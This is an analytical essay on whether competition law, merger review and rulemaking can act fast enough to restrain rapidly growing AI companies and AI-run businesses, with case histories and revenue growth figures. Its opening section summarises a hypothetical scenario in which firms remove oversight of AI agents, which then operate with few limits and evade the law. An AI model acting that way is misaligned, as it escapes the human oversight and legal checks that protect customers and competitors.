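# Enforcement speed versus the growth rate of AI-run enterprises

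## AI-run enterprises and the speed of enforcement: the question and the basic terms

Governments limit the power of companies mainly through competition law (called antitrust law in the US), licensing and regulation. Each follows a procedure in which officials gather evidence, the firm responds, an agency or court decides, and a higher court may review the decision. This takes months at best and often years. Some companies that develop or sell AI have been doubling their revenue in less than a year, and several writers expect businesses managed by AI systems to grow even faster. If they are right, a firm may have changed greatly by the time the restraint it prompted takes effect.

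The worry comes from a dispute about AI risk. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents one side of it through a hypothetical story. Firms begin by giving AI systems narrow tasks and checking the output. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They then set vaguer tasks and give the systems bank accounts, control of other AIs and the power to hire and fire so that they can carry them out. Firms that hold back lose business to firms that do not. AI agents under weaker constraints also have more options than other agents, since an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. Such competition would favour an AI told simply to make the business grow, with few limits on how. Hendrycks offers this as an argument from selection pressure, not as a description of any existing firm.

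A second argument is that AI-run firms could grow much larger than human ones. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, notes that human firms tend to stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. This happens largely because employees, managers and owners want different things and have to monitor one another. A company whose workers were all AIs loyal to the same person would avoid most of that cost. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) similarly observes that the obstacles to unbounded growth seem to be specific to humans.

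Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under Dai's post that institutions already keep companies from gaining too much power, and that he saw no strong reason to expect them to stop doing so. The economist Robin Hanson holds the broader view that competition and liability will restrain AI systems much as they restrain companies. A question-and-answer page on AI risk, *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways...?*, presents his position along with the objection that it assumes AI systems will obey the law in the first place. Still, governments have considerable leverage. As IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* points out, an enterprise needs capital, supplies, distribution and a legal entity, and it gets each of them in markets whose rules national governments largely set.

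The counterargument is that the law acts too slowly. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, in an essay on EU competition law for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, expect enforcement to weaken as AI development speeds up. A fine imposed several years late may not restore competition, because rivals may already have left the market and the offender has collected years of profit. But they also conclude that the law would stay effective in many of the scenarios they consider.

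The disagreement also extends beyond speed. Dai suspects that governments may lose the will to restrain such firms, because countries limit monopolies partly for being inefficient, and an AI-run monopoly might not be. Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, raises a related doubt: if AI systems can detect what consumers want without prices, competitive markets lose one of their traditional benefits. Shah thinks that countries limit monopolies mainly because of domestic political pressure against concentrated power, and that this pressure would remain. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), several governments require human oversight of major business decisions, and other countries promptly offer the automated companies tax incentives to move. Faster courts would do little to stop this. Of these disagreements, the one about speed is the easiest to check against existing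 records.

### AI-run enterprises and AI companies

An AI-run enterprise is a business in which AI systems make most management and operating decisions, regardless of which humans own it or sign for it. A person may hold all the shares, sign the lease and be the registered director, but the business is still AI-run if AI systems set its prices, choose its suppliers and decide where it expands.

The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI. Such a firm would buy computing power instead of recruiting, and run more copies of its best engineer, its best manager or a whole team that had worked well together. The essay puts only 25% confidence in this picture. It also says that one giant firm is not inevitable, because internal planning can drift away from what customers will pay for, and profit and loss remain the outside check.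 *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes something more modest. Firms can already automate both production and distribution for a growing number of goods and services. If automated payments and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically) were added, a system could in principle operate indefinitely without human oversight.

An AI company is a firm that develops or sells AI and is run by people. It can use its own models heavily and still be an AI company, as long as people make most of the decisions about what to build, what to charge and what to buy.

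There are two reasons to distinguish AI companies from AI-run enterprises. The first is that most of the available growth figures come from AI companies, while AI-run enterprises are still small. Rapid sales at an AI company reflect demand for AI and are not evidence that a business grows faster when AI manages it. The figures could overstate how fast AI-run enterprises would grow, because AI companies may be enjoying an exceptional boom that an AI-run shipping agent or clothing shop would never see. They could also understate it, because human managers and slow hiring may be holding AI companies back. The second reason is legal. An authority can question the executives of an AI company, who have careers and reputations to lose, but the nominal director of an AI-run enterprise may have little idea why the business did what it did.

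The boundary between human-run and AI-run firms will not always be easy to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which companies improve one department at a time and never plan to become fully automated. A firm could pass from human to AI management without an outsider being able to say when.

### Doubling time and enforcement delay

Doubling time is the time a firm takes to double in size, measured here by revenue unless another measure is named. A firm with revenue of $10 million a year and a doubling time of six months reaches $20 million after six months, $40 million after a year, and $160 million after two years. A firm that starts at the same size but takes two years to double reaches $20 million in those two years. In general, a firm that starts at size S and has doubling time d reaches S × 2^(t/d) after time t, if d stays constant. It rarely does for long, because growth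 usually slows as a firm runs out of new customers.

The other timescale is enforcement delay, the time between the conduct or growth that calls for action and a restraint that binds the firm. A restraint binds when the firm must obey it now. Opening an investigation does not bind the firm, and neither does a finding of guilt that a court has suspended during an appeal. The delay has five stages.

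1. Noticing. An authority has to learn that there is something to act on. Hua and Belfield think highly capable AI could make this harder by helping a firm to hide a cartel or the extent of its market power.

2. Investigating. Officials collect documents and data and work out which market the firm competes in. For AI this is awkward, as Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, explain. The sector depends on data and computing power more than on conventional products, and courts have yet to settle whether models, chips and cloud services form one market or several.

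3. Deciding. An agency or a court hears the firm's defence and rules on it.

4. Appealing. The firm takes the ruling to a higher court, which may suspend the order in the meantime.

5. Carrying out the remedy. The firm changes its conduct, opens its systems to rivals or sells part of itself. Hua and Belfield expect break-ups to be easier where a company's AI consists of separate services with defined connections between them, and harder where it is a single agent. They also note that computing power is easier to transfer to a competitor than skilled staff or data.

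A firm can keep growing through all five stages unless a temporary order stops it. A reform that halves the time for a decision may shorten the total delay only slightly if most of that delay comes from noticing the problem or from appeals.

### The legal tools

Merger control is government review of mergers and acquisitions, usually before they close. In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits deals whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Reviewing a deal before it closes puts the authority in a strong position because the firm has to wait. But merger control covers only growth by purchase, so a firm that expands by running more copies of its own AI workers does not trigger a review. Dai and Shah disagreed about mergers between monopolies in different industries. Dai read the American test as allowing them because the two firms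 never competed. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would prohibit them, but said he would want to ask a lawyer.

Authorities bring cases against firms that are already powerful for monopolisation (the American term) or abuse of dominance (the European term). American cases are based on the Sherman Act of 1890. The authority generally has to prove that the firm has market power and that it gained or kept that power by improper means, such as shutting rivals out of something they need. These cases concern past conduct, and all five stages of delay apply to them.

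In rulemaking, an agency writes general rules under powers that a legislature has given it. A new rule can apply to every firm in a sector at once, including firms that have done nothing wrong, but the agency normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result in court. Licensing is a closely related tool in which a firm needs permission to operate, and the regulator can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it.

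Interim measures are temporary orders that bind a firm while the case against it continues. US courts call the main form a preliminary injunction. These orders restrain the firm sooner than a final ruling would, but before anyone has fully tested the evidence.

An ex ante rule is a duty that applies in advance to every firm of a defined kind, with no need to prove a violation. For example, the EU's Digital Markets Act places such duties on large digital platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Much of the argument therefore takes place before regulators consider any particular firm.

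Antitrust law generally does not forbid a firm to grow through success alone, so effective restraint requires more than fast enforcement. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the American statutes as aimed at reductions in competition, which courts judge case by case. Some academics and enforcers would like the law to disfavour large businesses as such. Unless they prevail, an AI-run enterprise that simply served its customers better could become very large, however fast antitrust enforcement was.

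### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a version of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge used the example of the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but too much else depended on the car. Collingridge attributed the difficulty to this dependence, because changing one established technology requires changing many others.

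A growing firm follows the same pattern. While it is small, an authority could restrain it easily but has little evidence of harm. Once the evidence exists, customers, suppliers and investors rely on the firm and will resist restraints on it. Fast growth shortens the period in between, when an authority knows enough to act and can still do so easily. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much others depend on the firm, because a firm may grow sixteenfold and remain easy to replace if its customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon.

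Since mistakes are certain and prediction is poor, Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open instead of relying on one. Croy (1996) objected in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that staying correctable costs money, and that someone who cannot predict the harms cannot tell how much correctability is worth buying. Croy thought most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems right for AI-run enterprises too, since nobody knows what they will do, but abuse of market power is a familiar harm.

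Regulation has historically worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lagged and then caught up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Regulators caught up best when a technology did harm in familiar ways, and worst when its capabilities were diffuse and loosely defined. Late regulation also counted as a success only because the environment did not collapse suddenly and irreversibly in the meantime. Late enforcement in a market would similarly require rivals to survive until the remedy arrives, which Hua and Belfield doubt they will.

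The "pacing problem" is a more direct complaint about speed. The name comes from a project at Arizona State University and the book that followed it, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that technologies such as computing and DNA sequencing were improving exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over the same decades. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. He suggests remedies including expedited rulemaking, specialised courts, mandatory periodic reviews and laws that expire unless renewed.

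Marchant was mostly concerned with rules that no longer fit because the technology had changed in kind. A rule may still fit a fast-growing firm well, but the firm has changed in size by the time anyone applies it. General prohibitions like those in the Sherman Act go out of date more slowly than an ozone standard, but a case under them can still end too late.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two are better kept separate here. An authority can foresee a harm and still act too slowly to prevent it. Shorter procedures would help with that, but they would not help an authority that doesn't know what to prohibit. An ex ante rule avoids much of the delay because it applies early, but its drafters have to choose its terms before they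 know what the firms it covers will do.

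## How long merger review, antitrust cases and new rules take

Merger review is the quickest of the main procedures, and delay does the least harm there because the companies cannot complete their deal while they wait. An antitrust case against an already powerful firm lasts several times as long, and the firm often carries on as before until the case ends. How long a new rule takes depends largely on whether an agency already has the power to write it. If a legislature has to act first, the rule can take longer than a court case.

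### Merger review in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and then usually to wait 30 days before closing. Most deals get no further attention, and the agencies can end the wait early. They did so for 35% of reported deals in the first three months of 2026, according to *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026), part of the law firm Dechert's series of reports tracking merger investigations.

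An agency that is worried about a deal issues a second request, a demand for documents and data. This extends the waiting period until the companies have complied, and normally for 30 days after that. Compliance can take months, and companies often sign agreements that give the agency more time. The agency then drops the matter, negotiates a settlement (often the sale of part of a business) or sues to block the deal, unless the companies have already abandoned it.

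Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) puts the average "significant" investigation at 12.3 months in 2025, counted from the announcement of the deal, a record for the series. The average fell to 10.8 months in the first quarter of 2026 and 9.2 in the second, and Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) gives 9.9 months for the half-year. The samples are small, with 16 investigations in 2025, four in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second. The 2025 average includes the investigation of Safran's deal with RTX, which the new administration inherited and which lasted more than 23 months. The other 15 averaged about 11.6 months. The median fell less than the mean, from 11.6 months in 2025 to 10.8 in the first half of 2026.

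Dechert's 16 investigations of 2025 were eight settlements, five lawsuits, two closing statements (in which an agency explains why it took no action) and one abandoned deal. Dechert leaves out investigations that end without a public announcement, as most have in recent years. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, partly fills the gap by adding second requests that the merging companies disclosed themselves, for instance in securities filings. For the first half of 2026, Akin Gump found that investigations averaged 9.9 months when an agency announced the outcome, the same as Dechert's figure, and 8.2 months when they closed without a statement. The overall average was 9.1 months.

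Even the wider sample misses undisclosed cases. The agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal year 2025 and had published outcomes for only 14 when Akin Gump wrote. Since the undisclosed cases seem to be quicker, Dechert's averages probably overstate the length of an ordinary second request. They are a better guide to contested deals, the kind a dominant firm would probably propose.

A lawsuit adds about seven months. The two merger suits filed in 2025 that reached a court decision took 157 and 250 days, and Dechert advises companies to allow 16 to 22 months in total if they want to keep the option of fighting in court. States can still sue after federal clearance. In 2026 a coalition of states sued to block Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had closed its eight-month investigation of the deal.

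Little of this time is enforcement delay in the sense used here, because from the start the companies are barred from combining, though each can still grow on its own.

### Merger review in the European Union

The European Commission's deadlines look much tighter. Phase I lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies. If the Commission still has serious doubts, it opens Phase II, which lasts another 90 working days. Offers of remedies and agreed extensions can lengthen Phase II to 125 working days. Together, the two phases can therefore take up to 160 working days, or between seven and eight months.

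Difficult cases take about twice as long, mainly because the deadlines run only from formal notification. Before notifying, companies normally discuss a draft with officials until the officials consider it complete. Phase I cases that ended with remedies in 2025 took 11.9 months on average from the announcement of the deal, and the companies spent ten of those months in talks before notification. Phase II cases took 15.5 months, with 8.4 before notification and 7.1 after.

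The Commission can also pause the review deadline, typically when companies are late in providing information it has requested. It did so in both Phase II cases that ended in 2025, and in one of them the companies also agreed to an extension. Phase II cases in 2024 averaged 22.5 months, partly because the merger of Korean Air and Asiana Airlines took 39.5 months.

Cases in the first half of 2026 went faster. Two Phase I cases with remedies closed in about 7.8 months, without extensions, and the one Phase II case took 14.1 months. Dechert does not treat this as a new norm and still tells companies that expect to offer remedies in Phase I to plan for 11 to 12 months. Since 2019, Phase I cases have taken another 5.3 months on average when the Commission insisted on approving the buyer of a divested business before the main deal closed.

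Long reviews are rare, however. In 2025, companies notified the Commission of 384 deals. It completed only 11 significant investigations that year, and nearly 90% of cases went through simplified procedures. Other deals never reach the Commission. From 2021 it accepted referrals of deals too small for either EU or national review, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that it could not. Faster reviews would have made no difference to Microsoft's takeover of the AI start-up Inflection, because the ruling ended its referral.

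### Antitrust cases at the European Commission

An EU antitrust case begins with a complaint or with the Commission's own inquiries. Officials inspect premises, request documents and may then open formal proceedings. If they intend to find a violation, they send the firm a statement of objections, give it access to the case file and hear its defence. The case can end in a prohibition decision, which finds a violation and may impose a fine, or in a commitment decision, which makes the firm's promises binding without finding that it broke the law.

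The most quoted average durations are 45 months for antitrust cases ending in prohibition decisions and 26 months for those ending in commitments. Both figures appear in *Fixing the fix?*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer about a study of EU antitrust remedies. A consortium led by the law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA carried out the study for the European Commission. According to *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, written by consortium members and also published by Wolters Kluwer, the consortium collected all 108 non-cartel decisions from January 2003 to the end of 2022, of which 57 were prohibitions and 51 were commitments.

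Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024) found much longer times in another study for the Commission, *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*. Prohibitions took an average of 4.7 years (about 56 months) and commitments 4.1 years (about 49 months). The team counted from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came earlier. They had considered counting from the formal opening of proceedings, but the Commission's competition department thought this would not reflect the true duration.

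The blog post's averages are probably shorter because they are measured from a later starting point, although the post does not specify one. The choice of cases can hardly explain the gap. Both studies cover nearly the same commitment decisions (51 in one, 52 in the other, of which Steppe and colleagues could date 40), yet the averages differ by almost two years. For prohibitions, leaving out the cartel cases raises Steppe and colleagues' average to 5.0 years. The longer figures are the better measure of how long a firm stays unrestrained, but even they leave out any time before someone complained or an official took a first step.

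Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025) gives an average of five years for investigations of both anti-competitive agreements and abuse of dominance, but the detailed figures it cites cover only cartel cases, which took an average of 1,841 days between 2008 and 2023. Five years is slightly low for dominance cases, as Steppe and colleagues found that prohibition decisions for abuse of dominance took 5.6 years.

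Prohibition decisions took 6.8 years on average when the case followed a formal complaint and 4.2 years when the Commission started it on its own initiative. Commitment decisions took 3.6 years if the Commission never issued a statement of objections and 4.6 years if it did. The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), a call for evidence on reform, attributes part of the delay to the growing volume of digital data and to long arguments over which documents in the file are confidential. Steppe and colleagues asked lawyers about duration, and two-thirds of the 169 who answered thought proceedings took too long. About 8% worried that decisions in fast-moving markets might be out of date by the time they were issued, and some gave Microsoft as the example.

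Appeals take further time. Firms challenged 60% of the prohibition decisions in court, compared with 12% of the commitment decisions. In Europe, an appeal does not usually delay enforcement further, because the decision stays in force unless a court suspends it. But the final outcome remains uncertain, sometimes for decades. The chipmaker AMD complained about Intel's rebates in 2000, and Hanke (2026), in *A Story of Lengthy Proceedings and Unexplored Shortcuts*, describes a General Court judgment of December 2025 as the end of that case.

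A remedy can also come into force and achieve little. *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) lists the results for twelve cases that a consortium examined in depth. The consortium judged fewer than half of the remedies fully effective. In 2004, the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without its media player. Microsoft complied in full, but the order had no effect on the market. The Commission also ordered Microsoft to give rivals technical information. That order was partly effective, but only after years of dispute over incomplete documentation.

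In a 2009 case, the chip designer Rambus promised to cap its patent royalties, but prices fell less than expected because the market had already adjusted to the old ones. Lateness was only one cause of such failures. Remedies that regulated a firm's behaviour did worse than those that changed its structure, and most of the problems were in the older cases.

### Four cases against technology companies

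There is no comparable average for American monopolisation cases, which are few and vary widely. Individual cases show more clearly than any average what takes up the time.

In *United States v. Microsoft*, the Justice Department and a group of states sued on 18 May 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, above all against Netscape's web browser. The trial opened five months later. The judge issued his findings of fact in November 1999 and ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law. In June 2000 he ordered the company to split in two, but suspended the order during the appeal. On 28 June 2001 the appeals court upheld the central finding of illegal conduct but overturned the break-up order. The government then settled for restrictions on Microsoft's behaviour, which a court largely approved in November 2002, four and a half years after the complaint.

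The appeals court was uneasy that just over six years had passed since the first conduct at issue, remarking that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The judges wrote that by the time a court can rule, the firms and products will probably have changed so much that it is hard to design a remedy. They added that innovation may already have made the conduct obsolete, though this does not make it harmless.

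**Google Shopping.** Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission in November 2009 that Google was demoting rival shopping services in its search results. The Commission opened formal proceedings in November 2010 and spent much of the next four years negotiating commitments, which it then rejected. It sent a statement of objections in April 2015 and fined Google €2.42 billion on 27 June 2017. Google changed its results pages that September, almost eight years after the complaint. The General Court upheld the main findings in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024. The length of the case again depends on the starting point. Paul, Weiss says it took over seven years, which is correct only if counted from the complaint, since the formal proceedings took six years and seven months.

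**United States v. Google (search).** The FTC closed an investigation of Google's search business in January 2013. The Justice Department sued on 20 October 2020 over contracts in which Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The trial began nearly three years later, in September 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He held a second trial on remedies in spring 2025 and announced his decision on 2 September 2025. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed the following month.

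OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the complaint and before the trial. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Nobody at the first trial had testified that AI products were a near-term threat to search engines, but the subject came up with the first witness at the remedies hearing. This made him more cautious about the remedy, because well-funded AI companies might now provide some of the competition it was meant to restore. He refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser and allowed Google to go on paying for default placement, but he prohibited exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He also applied the prohibition to Google's Gemini assistant, so that the company could not repeat the same conduct in AI.

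**FTC v. Meta.** Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the FTC let both deals close. It sued to undo them on 9 December 2020. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had not supported its claim about Facebook's market share. He accepted an amended version in January 2022, and the trial began in April 2025. Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, almost five years after the original complaint. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

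The passage of time affected the outcome of this case more directly than it did Google's. The statute that the FTC relied on allows an injunction against a firm that is breaking the law or about to, so Boasberg required proof that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, even if it had held such power earlier. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, with Snapchat as the main rival. But by then Meta's users were spending most of their time on short videos from strangers. Friends' posts accounted for 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Boasberg concluded that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and held no monopoly. He noted that his 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned TikTok.

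### Did the delay defeat enforcement, or show that it was unnecessary?

One can read these histories as a series of defeats caused by delay. Netscape never recovered, and by the time the Microsoft settlement took effect, Internet Explorer had over 90% of the browser market. Google kept its default contracts through five years of litigation, and the court then moderated the remedy because the market had changed. The FTC might have won against Meta if it had tried the same case in 2016, before TikTok existed in the United States. On this view, a slow case lets a firm keep its profits in the meantime and cite any new competitor that appears as evidence in its defence.

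On the opposite reading, the markets corrected themselves. The government described Facebook's position as a durable monopoly, yet within a few years a newcomer had drawn away so much attention that Facebook and Instagram had to copy its format. ChatGPT became the first serious challenge to Google search in two decades without the help of a court order. A faster court might have broken up a company based on a market definition that was about to go out of date. A break-up is very hard to reverse, so Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct easily would weigh against it.

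The second reading is stronger for Meta than for Google, because Boasberg found no current monopoly, while Mehta found a violation and had only to choose a remedy. But the arrival of a rival in 2018 or 2022 is poor evidence about the years before it. Users and advertisers may have had worse terms throughout those years, as the Microsoft judges recognised. Enforcement may also have helped the newcomers to emerge. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, has argued that the case against Microsoft made the company wary of crushing young internet firms, including Google. If so, a slow case can change a company's behaviour well before any ruling binds it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe how Microsoft would have behaved without the lawsuit.

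The markets corrected themselves because the newcomers could afford to enter on a huge scale. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was already a large company in China, and OpenAI had Microsoft's money. Whether the same would happen with a fast-growing AI-run enterprise depends on whether its rivals can grow as fast as it does. If they can, five years is ample time for one of them to overtake it. But an enterprise with a lead in capital or computing power that others cannot match could secure its hold on the market in the same five years.

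Sometimes the wait before a lawsuit was longer than the litigation, and quicker trials would not have shortened that wait. The FTC sued over Instagram more than eight years after the purchase, and the trial court then took just under five years to rule. The Justice Department filed its search case almost eight years after the FTC had closed its own investigation.

### Writing new rules

American agencies usually write rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency studies the problem and drafts a rule. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews the draft, normally for up to 90 days. The agency then publishes the proposal and accepts comments from anyone, commonly for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the comments, answer the important ones and explain its final choice. A significant rule then returns to the White House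 for another review. The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 for a major rule. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, such as an emergency.

The minimum periods add up to well under a year, but actual rules take much longer. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In a 2012 report, it found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. Sixteen rules are too few for a reliable average across the government, and safety standards are known to be slow. Since the public comment period usually lasts only a month or two, most of the time must go into analysis, drafting and review.

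Courts can then strike the rule down. In January 2023 the FTC proposed to prohibit most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. It finished the rule quickly, in April 2024, but a federal court set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC also proposed a new merger notification form in June 2023 and brought it into force in February 2025. By April 2026, Dechert reports, a court had vacated it and the old form was back. Each rule took the agency more than a year to make and then applied to firms briefly or not at all.

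If no agency has the necessary power, a legislature has to pass a law first. The EU has recently passed several such laws for technology companies, including the Digital Markets Act. The Commission proposed it on 15 December 2020, the Parliament and member states adopted it in September 2022, and it began to apply in May 2023. In September 2023 the Commission designated the first six gatekeepers, using size criteria set out in the law, and they had to comply by 7 March 2024. The Commission opened its first investigations within weeks of that deadline, and on 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

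The first binding duties took effect 39 months after the proposal, and the first fines came after 52 months. A dominance case that started on the same day and ran for the average 5.6 years would have ended in mid-2026, so the law was somewhat quicker. The advantage is larger for later violations. The first investigations under the Act took about 13 months, because the Commission no longer had to define a market or prove dominance. Legislators spend the time to pass the law only once, and each later case benefits as long as the law covers the right businesses. The list of services that legislators settled in 2022 includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no separate category for generative AI.

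The EU's AI Act has taken longer. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021 with no specific duties for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament was still working on its position, and legislators then added a chapter on such models. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties arrive in stages:

- Prohibitions of certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.
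- Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those developers dates from August 2026.
- Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late. The later dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

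A company selling a hiring system would come under the main duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The postponement also shows that a deadline set in law can be delayed. Companies had lobbied for more time, and several member states also needed it because they had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

### The durations compared

The table gives the total time for each procedure and the stage that accounts for most of it. The starting points differ, which tends to make the American court cases look shorter. Their figures begin with the complaint in court, after the government has finished its investigation, while the EU averages include the investigation.

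| Process | Typical duration | Stage that takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| US merger, significant investigation | 12.3 months in 2025, 9.9 in the first half of 2026, from announcement | Investigation, including the second request |
| US merger, investigation and lawsuit | 16 to 22 months | Investigation, in most cases |
| EU merger, Phase I with remedies | 11.9 months in 2025, about 7.8 in two cases in 2026 | Talks before notification |
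| EU merger, Phase II | 15.5 months in 2025, 14.1 in one case in 2026 | Talks before notification (8.4 months in 2025) |
| EU antitrust, commitment decision | 4.1 years from complaint or first step | Investigation and negotiation |
| EU antitrust, prohibition decision | 4.7 years, or 5.6 for abuse of dominance, before appeals | Investigation and the firm's defence |
| US monopolisation case | 4.5 to 5 years from complaint to remedy or dismissal, before later appeals | Preparation for trial (Google, Meta); trial, appeal and settlement (Microsoft) |
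| US notice-and-comment rule | About 4 years in a sample of 16, ranging from 1 to 14 | Analysis, drafting and review |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 39 months from proposal to first duties, 52 to first fines | Legislation (21 months) |
| EU AI Act | 45 months from proposal to first prohibitions, 79 to most high-risk duties | Legislation (39 months) and the transition for high-risk systems (40 months) |

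## How fast AI companies and AI-run businesses can grow

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the increase at roughly 13.5 times. At that rate, revenue doubled about 3.75 times in twelve months (2^3.75 ≈ 13.5), or once every 3.2 months on average.

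People run Anthropic, however, so any estimate for a successful AI-run enterprise also needs an argument about what keeps human-run firms from growing faster.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed considerably during 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's amended share prospectus, which lists revenue of $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025, $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue doubles in 2.3 months at 144% quarterly growth and in 5.4 months at 47%.

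AI companies more often publish a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that this came to about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 and calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. If October's growth were typical, Anthropic's run rate would double in a little over five months.

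Growth is slower when measured over a longer window. Press reports put the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, and growing from there to $81 billion in three months implies a doubling time of more than nine months. This is only a rough check, because the July figure may have been calculated differently. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

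OpenAI has grown more steadily. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI, report that its run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion one year later. Tripling in a year means doubling every 7.6 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted growth curves to OpenAI's reported revenue and found that growth slowed at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at an annual rate of 13.8 times from March to December 2023, with a wide margin of error (9.5 to 20), and 3.2 times from then until August 2025. OpenAI's revenue therefore roughly tripled every year from the end of 2023 to August 2026.

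OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, a doubling time of just over five months, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth then seems to have stopped. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's target.

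These figures are hard to compare. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, another extrapolated measure, was nearing $70 billion. But the $10 billion that OpenAI earned in that quarter comes to $40 billion a year, and the Journal's figure for about the same date was $50 billion. A growing company's run rate at the end of a quarter will exceed its average for the quarter, but hardly by 75%. Comparing the $70 billion with August's $40 billion would suggest that OpenAI's revenue was doubling in less than two months. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annual recurring revenue.

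Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI counts only the portion it receives from the cloud provider, while Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays. You and Bye note that this makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. The difference affects growth rates less, as long as the share of sales made through these platforms stays about the same.

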